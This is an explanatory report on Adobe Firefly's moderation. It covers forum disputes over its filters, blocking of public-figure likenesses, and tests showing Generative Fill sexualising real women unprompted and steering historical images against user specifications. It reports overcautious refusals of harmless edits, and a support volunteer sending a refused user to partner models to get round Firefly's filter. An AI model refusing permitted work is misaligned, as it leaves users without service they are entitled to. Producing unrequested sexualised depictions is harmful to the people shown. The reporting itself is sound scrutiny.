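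Most of the people defending Adobe on the forum are volunteers. One of them, c.pfaffenbichler, argued in *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI user guidelines* that Generative Fill sends pictures to Adobe's servers, where they could become a legal problem for the company. At first this persuaded locusofeden, a photographer who had been complaining about the filter. A few weeks later locusofeden remembered editing many nudes in Lightroom, which had stored them on Adobe's servers without any problem. That is a good counterargument, and it is supported by Adobe's general policy, which allows explicit content in private storage.

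c.pfaffenbichler made a stronger version of the argument later, in March 2025, writing in the Generative Fill thread that Adobe isn't censoring anyone's pictures but "refusing to create new content based on (some of) them". Storing a customer's nude photograph does differ from generating a new one, for which Adobe shares responsibility. This is a good reason to refuse requests to draw or alter a naked body, but a weak reason to refuse JuanTrujillo, the photographer in that exchange, who sometimes wanted only a patch of sky. If Adobe's concern is what it creates, it could assess only the sky it generates.

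Another volunteer pointed out that schools and businesses use Adobe's products widely. This is a good reason for strict default settings, since a teacher needs to know what a class might generate, but a weaker reason for giving adults with their own subscriptions no choice. In February 2024 a user suggested a filter that people could turn on or off, and a few months later another proposed different limits for different countries.

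The user who proposed limits by country also wrote that Adobe is a private company and "can do whatever they like". That is nearly true under Adobe's terms, which let it block requests at its sole discretion. In January 2025, a customer objected that a company that charges for a service has to provide it to people who follow the rules, but Adobe's terms don't include that obligation. A refusal that the terms allow can still be unreasonable, and Adobe itself has treated mistaken refusals as errors to reduce.

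Adobe has said little in these discussions. In April 2025, an employee called users' insights "valuable" and promised to share them with the team. In 2026, Toutsi merged further requests into one of the threads.

The rule's wording has shifted in the photographers' favour. The Guidelines, as quoted in November 2023 and February 2024, told users not to "create, upload, or share" forbidden content, including explicit nudity. The May 2026 version uses only "create" in the nudity clause. Read literally, the clause no longer covers a photographer who uploads a nude and asks for a wider background. Adobe hasn't explained whether it intended that. The reference image that Toutsi rejected for nudity dates from two months before the revision.

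## How does Firefly treat real people and politics, and what gets through?

The Guidelines don't forbid pictures of politicians or other famous people, but Firefly's own models seldom produce a recognisable likeness. Adobe keeps most public figures out of the training data, and Firefly may also refuse a prompt that names one.

### Training data and names

According to Adobe's help page *Firefly issues and errors*, Firefly can generate only those public figures whose pictures Adobe Stock offers for commercial use. That excludes editorial pictures, the category for news photographs, which covers most photographs of politicians at work. Ely Greenfield, chief technology officer for Adobe's digital media business, went further in an interview, saying Firefly had never "seen" a picture of Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The Stack's *Adobe’s new generative AI model won’t give you an image* repeated the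 remark in 2024 and described the omission as a deliberate step against convincing fakes.

Outsiders can't check Greenfield's claim because Adobe doesn't publish the training set. Images made with Midjourney got into it, probably because Adobe Stock's reviewers missed them, so pictures of a few politicians may have got in the same way.

In 2025, a reporter for GZERO Media's *Adobe’s Firefly is impressive and promises it’s copyright-safe* asked for a video of Trump waving to a crowd and got "some other guy". The reporter blamed "content rules around politics", but the lack of Trump images in Firefly's training data would explain the result just as well, as would a filter that removes his name from the prompt, which early Firefly did with Vanna White's.

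In *Refine your content policies, please*, wallander (2024) describes asking for an emoji with Donald Trump's hair and getting a message that the request didn't meet Adobe's content requirements. Missing data can't explain this refusal, because Firefly could still have drawn a yellow face with some kind of hair. A filter probably reacted to the name. In a German brochure on ethics and bias, Adobe writes that its test teams draw up block and deny lists for prompts, but it hasn't published the names on them. An Adobe employee came closer to confirming such filtering in a forum thread where António also posted, writing that safety design "can sometimes restrict certain themes, including depictions of public figures or religious content".

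wallander thought that Adobe's AI should be able to tell a silly request from a "nefarious deepfake". Two volunteers replied with different reasons for the limit. One wrote that Adobe wants to prevent misuse, which agrees with The Stack's account. The other, droopydog500, thought that Adobe was protecting businesses from legal claims and that the difference between parody and deepfake hardly mattered.

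Adobe's contracts support droopydog500. Adobe's promise to defend some business customers also covers claims over publicity and privacy rights, so Adobe would bear some of the cost if Firefly put a celebrity's face in an advertisement. This gives Adobe a reason to block harmless likenesses as well as deceptive ones.

### Uploaded photographs

The gap in the training data doesn't protect someone whose photograph a user uploads. The photograph already shows the person's face, so a model can extend or alter the picture without having been trained on images of that person.

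In 2024, The Stack uploaded a picture of Trump to Firefly Image 3 through a feature called Structure Reference and asked it to "use the person in the reference photo eating a burger". The result didn't show Trump. This was a single quick check, and Structure Reference was a poor choice for it because the feature is meant to copy the arrangement of a picture and might have failed to preserve anyone's face.

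Generative Fill is a harder test because it edits part of a photograph and leaves the rest unchanged. In January 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine showed an altered picture of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament, with a bare midriff and a top and skirt in place of her dress. Nine blamed "automation by Photoshop" during resizing. Adobe replied that any changes "would have required human intervention and approval", according to The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine’s photo-editing excuse* (2024). Both statements can be true, because Photoshop's expand tool can add such details without a prompt, as the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, explained, but a person still has to accept the result.

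TV Tonight's *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all* (2024) describes an experiment by the journalist Cam Wilson, who tried to recreate the picture for the news site Crikey. Wilson used a new Adobe account and photographs of six politicians, three women and three men, cropped just below the chest. He extended each photograph downwards using Generative Fill with an empty prompt and looked at the first three options.

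The men always got full-length trousers, whether they wore suits or T-shirts. Purcell got bikini briefs or tiny shorts, and Jacinta Allan, the state premier, got briefs in one picture. Pauline Hanson, a party leader, got a short dress in one picture and a bare midriff with sports tights in another. Only one picture showed a woman in trousers.

Wilson called the experiment "far from scientific", since it involved few attempts and the women's clothes differed from the men's. It can't show how often Photoshop does this, but it does show that Firefly's checks let through sexualised pictures of real women when the user hadn't asked for them to be undressed. Eight months earlier, the same feature had refused to extend a picture of legs in stockings. Briefs aren't explicit nudity, so the pictures may not have broken that clause of the Guidelines, but one might expect a filter strict enough to refuse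 swimwear to catch them.

Firefly may since have become stricter about famous faces. In December 2025, droopydog500 replied in *erra ao fazer meus videos* (Bryan38769806zdsa, 2025) that Firefly won't make videos from images containing the likeness of famous people. The claim comes from a volunteer, who didn't explain how Firefly would recognise them. A check for famous faces wouldn't protect a classmate or a former partner. Adobe's promise to defend business customers doesn't apply if a photograph they upload itself violates someone's rights.

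### The charge of political bias

In July 2025, *Adobe is compromised* (crimzoid27, 2025) accused Adobe of being "in the tank for the Trump Administration" after a failed request. An Adobe representative replied with the explanation about Adobe Stock and advised removing the reference to a famous person. Three months later, in *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI user guidelines*, a user who had tried to mention the president called Adobe's staff "disgusting liberals". A volunteer, J E L, replied that Firefly blocks likenesses of all notable people, living or dead, "regardless of side".

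A neutral rule would draw complaints from both sides, but so would an erratic filter. Evidence of bias would require comparing matching prompts about opposing politicians, which neither user did. Greenfield named both Biden and Trump as people whose images Firefly had not been trained on, which is a small point in Adobe's favour.

J E L's version of the rule is also broader than Adobe's. Under it, Firefly could depict a politician who had posed for commercial stock pictures but not a rival who hadn't. The rule also doesn't explain every complaint. The October user posted twice, and one version of the post concerned "the President of the United States house". If the prompt was for the White House, Firefly didn't need to protect anyone's likeness. The refusal looks more like it came from the word filter that apparently rejected "US Marine Corps".

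A complaint about race is harder to assess. Walden (2026) reports in *Overt Racism* that Firefly refused, without giving a reason, to generate an image for an opinion piece. The piece was about an estimate that preventable racial disparities had caused 45,000 to 55,000 early deaths among Black people in Ohio over 20 years. Walden asked Adobe to explain the refusal and to check whether its filters suppress work on racial justice, but the only reply came from a volunteer who asked for the exact prompt.

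A filter reacting to words about death could have caused the refusal, since Firefly has also refused "pain". That would not fully answer Walden, because a filter that ignores race can still hamper people whose subject is the number of deaths in their community. Adobe could test for this by running similar prompts with different groups and causes of death, but it hasn't published such a test.

Adobe does ban political content in a different product, Adobe Advertising, which places advertisements for other companies. Adobe writes in its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code on disinformation, that it stopped allowing political content "via Adobe's Services" in summer 2020. The passage concerns advertising policy, although the phrase sounds as if it includes Firefly. The Guidelines contain no such ban, and a campaign can use Firefly to design a leaflet.

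### Historically false pictures

The best-known political complaint about Firefly concerns pictures it produced. In March 2024, *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reported tests by the news site Semafor. Google had just shut down Gemini's image generator over similar results. Asked for German soldiers in 1945, Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany. It also drew Black Vikings and put Black men and women among the delegates to the American constitutional convention of 1787. When Albergotti asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man, only one of the four pictures matched. The others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman.

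Adobe replied that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events", but admitted the pictures were "inadvertently off base". It said it trains on diverse data to avoid harmful stereotypes and can fix problems "through retraining or adjusting filters". The first part of the defence doesn't apply to the comic-book character, who was neither photorealistic nor historical. An Adobe customer had made the same complaint about an elderly white character in May 2023.

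These pictures came from steering, which means pushing a model's results in a chosen direction, rather than from blocking. Albergotti describes one common method, adding hidden instructions to a user's prompt, but Adobe didn't confirm using it. Diverse training data alone is unlikely to turn an old white man into a Black woman, so some further adjustment seems likely. The aim was reasonable for a prompt such as "a doctor", where the user hasn't specified a race, but Firefly evidently steered results even when the user had specified one or the historical subject determined it.

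Adobe has since replaced the model several times. Image 3 reached beta in April 2024, Image 4 Ultra followed a year later, and TechRadar's *Adobe integrates industry AI models for more powerful creative workflows* reported the public beta of Image 5 in October 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Semafor's tests on the newer models, so it is unclear whether Adobe fixed the problem.

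### How much gets through?

There appears to be no independent study of how often Firefly produces deepfakes, sexualised images, graphic violence or election falsehoods. Wilson's experiment comes closest, but it covers only six people. Research on other services gives some idea of what a proper test would involve.

In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (2025), Greene, Norton and Shapiro turned news headlines into 400 prompts for photographs of eight American politicians. They sent every prompt to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI each week for 18 weeks, or 7,200 requests per service. OpenAI blocked 17%, Stability AI 15% and StarryAI none.

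Those percentages leave out large differences. OpenAI rewrote the prompts it accepted, and only 1% of the rewritten ones still named a politician. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election, when its block rate suddenly rose to about 64%. Only three prompts were blocked every week on any service. A study of Firefly would therefore need to repeat its requests over time and look at the pictures as well as the refusals. Without checking the pictures, it would count GZERO's image of a stranger as a successful picture of Trump.

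Firefly's many mistaken refusals don't show that little harmful content gets through. A filter that wrongly blocks "overlooking" may also miss a harmful request in ordinary words. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of five image services, found that those better at rejecting harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. That tendency may not apply to Firefly, which was not among the five.

The Brennan Center (2025), an American policy institute, graded companies on the pledges they had made in an accord against deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections. It did not assess Adobe's models. Adobe met four of eight commitments, including work on technology to show where a picture came from, and partly met three. It failed the eighth, on assessing the risks of its own models, because its public statements didn't address the subject, though Adobe may have done such assessments without describing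 them. The Brennan Center also found no rules that directly addressed elections and no account of how Adobe enforces its policies on Firefly.

Adobe told the US Senate that it didn't consider tools for detecting AI images accurate enough, and that it was concentrating on Content Credentials. These labels can help a viewer who checks them, but they don't prevent anyone from making a fake. In a letter published in March 2026, Senator Warner asked Adobe and 16 other companies for concrete measures to anticipate, identify and counter manipulated media (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

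### Partner models

PetaPixel's *Adobe Shockingly Welcomes Third-Party AI Models to the Creative Cloud* (2025) reported that Adobe had added partner models in April 2025. By November 2026 Adobe listed dozens, from companies including Google, OpenAI, Runway, ByteDance and Kuaishou. The partner models' developers chose the training data, so Greenfield's assurance about Trump and Biden doesn't extend to these models. Adobe advertises one OpenAI model, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, for its "facial preservation", which is as useful for faking a portrait as for retouching one.

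The Guidelines still apply to what users make with these partner models, but it is less clear whose filters apply. According to Adobe's March 2026 security fact sheet (Adobe, 2026), a prompt passes through an Adobe gateway to the partner's model, and the result returns the same way. The gateway checks the user's credits and attaches Content Credentials. Adobe mentions no content filter on this route, though its terms allow it to block any prompt or result.

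One user's experience suggests that Firefly may apply an extra filter to third-party models. txiawd (2026), in *Do your third-party models such as GPT Image 2*, complained that Firefly refused to generate pictures that OpenAI's own site would. One volunteer doubted that moderation was stricter in Firefly and another thought it might be, but no Adobe employee answered. The complaint is plausible because the same model can behave differently depending on where people use it. *OVERT* found that DALL-E 3 refused far more harmless prompts on OpenAI's website than through its API.

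Adobe gives two accounts of how carefully it vets partner models. On a marketing page, it says it applies "the same rigorous review and ethical criteria" to them as to its own. In the fact sheet, however, it makes partners responsible for testing their models for harm and bias, and says it "does not validate the partner's attestations". Both statements could be technically true if Adobe reviews partners' written assurances without testing their models, but Adobe says it tests its own models extensively, so the review would not be meaningfully the same. The fact sheet is the better guide because it specifies who does the testing.

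The testing matters because partner models can be permissive. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven image generators with requests for pictures that would help someone cause harm, even if they didn't look shocking. On average, the generators refused only 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2, which Adobe offers in Firefly and Photoshop, followed instructions most closely, and about 95% of its assessed pictures scored above 4 on a measure of harm. An extra filter in Firefly could lower that figure, but nobody has measured it there.

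Toutsi nevertheless sent mengelmann to a partner model when Firefly refused an edit. A refusal from Firefly is therefore not Adobe's final decision on a picture. The workaround helps people whom Firefly has refused by mistake, but people whose requests break the Guidelines can try it too. To use partner models, people must be adults and accept a notice first. Companies can switch the models off for their staff, and Adobe Express for Education doesn't include them.

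The latest criticism concerns copyright more than harmful pictures. On 10 November 2026 Adobe (2026) announced that its Creative Agent, an assistant that follows instructions in ordinary language, would work across Firefly with Adobe's tools and other companies' models. Five days later, Ian Dean asked in Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model* what "commercially safe" covers once a customer picks another company's model. Dean accepted that Adobe's documentation explains the difference, but wanted a clearer warning when users generate content. Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* had raised a similar doubt in 2025.

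Dean's criticism is fair. Partner models don't change how Adobe trained its own models, but the name "Firefly" now covers both, so it is a poor label for what is safe.

Since 8 May 2026, Adobe (2026) has offered legal cover on certain paid plans for pictures and videos from Google's and OpenAI's models, except those in beta. ByteDance's and Kuaishou's models are not on the list. The cover in Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) extends to patents, copyright, moral rights "or similar rights" and trade secrets. Adobe doesn't mention publicity or privacy there, though its promise for Firefly's own models includes both. A company that turns to GPT Image because Firefly won't draw a celebrity may therefore have no cover if the celebrity sues.
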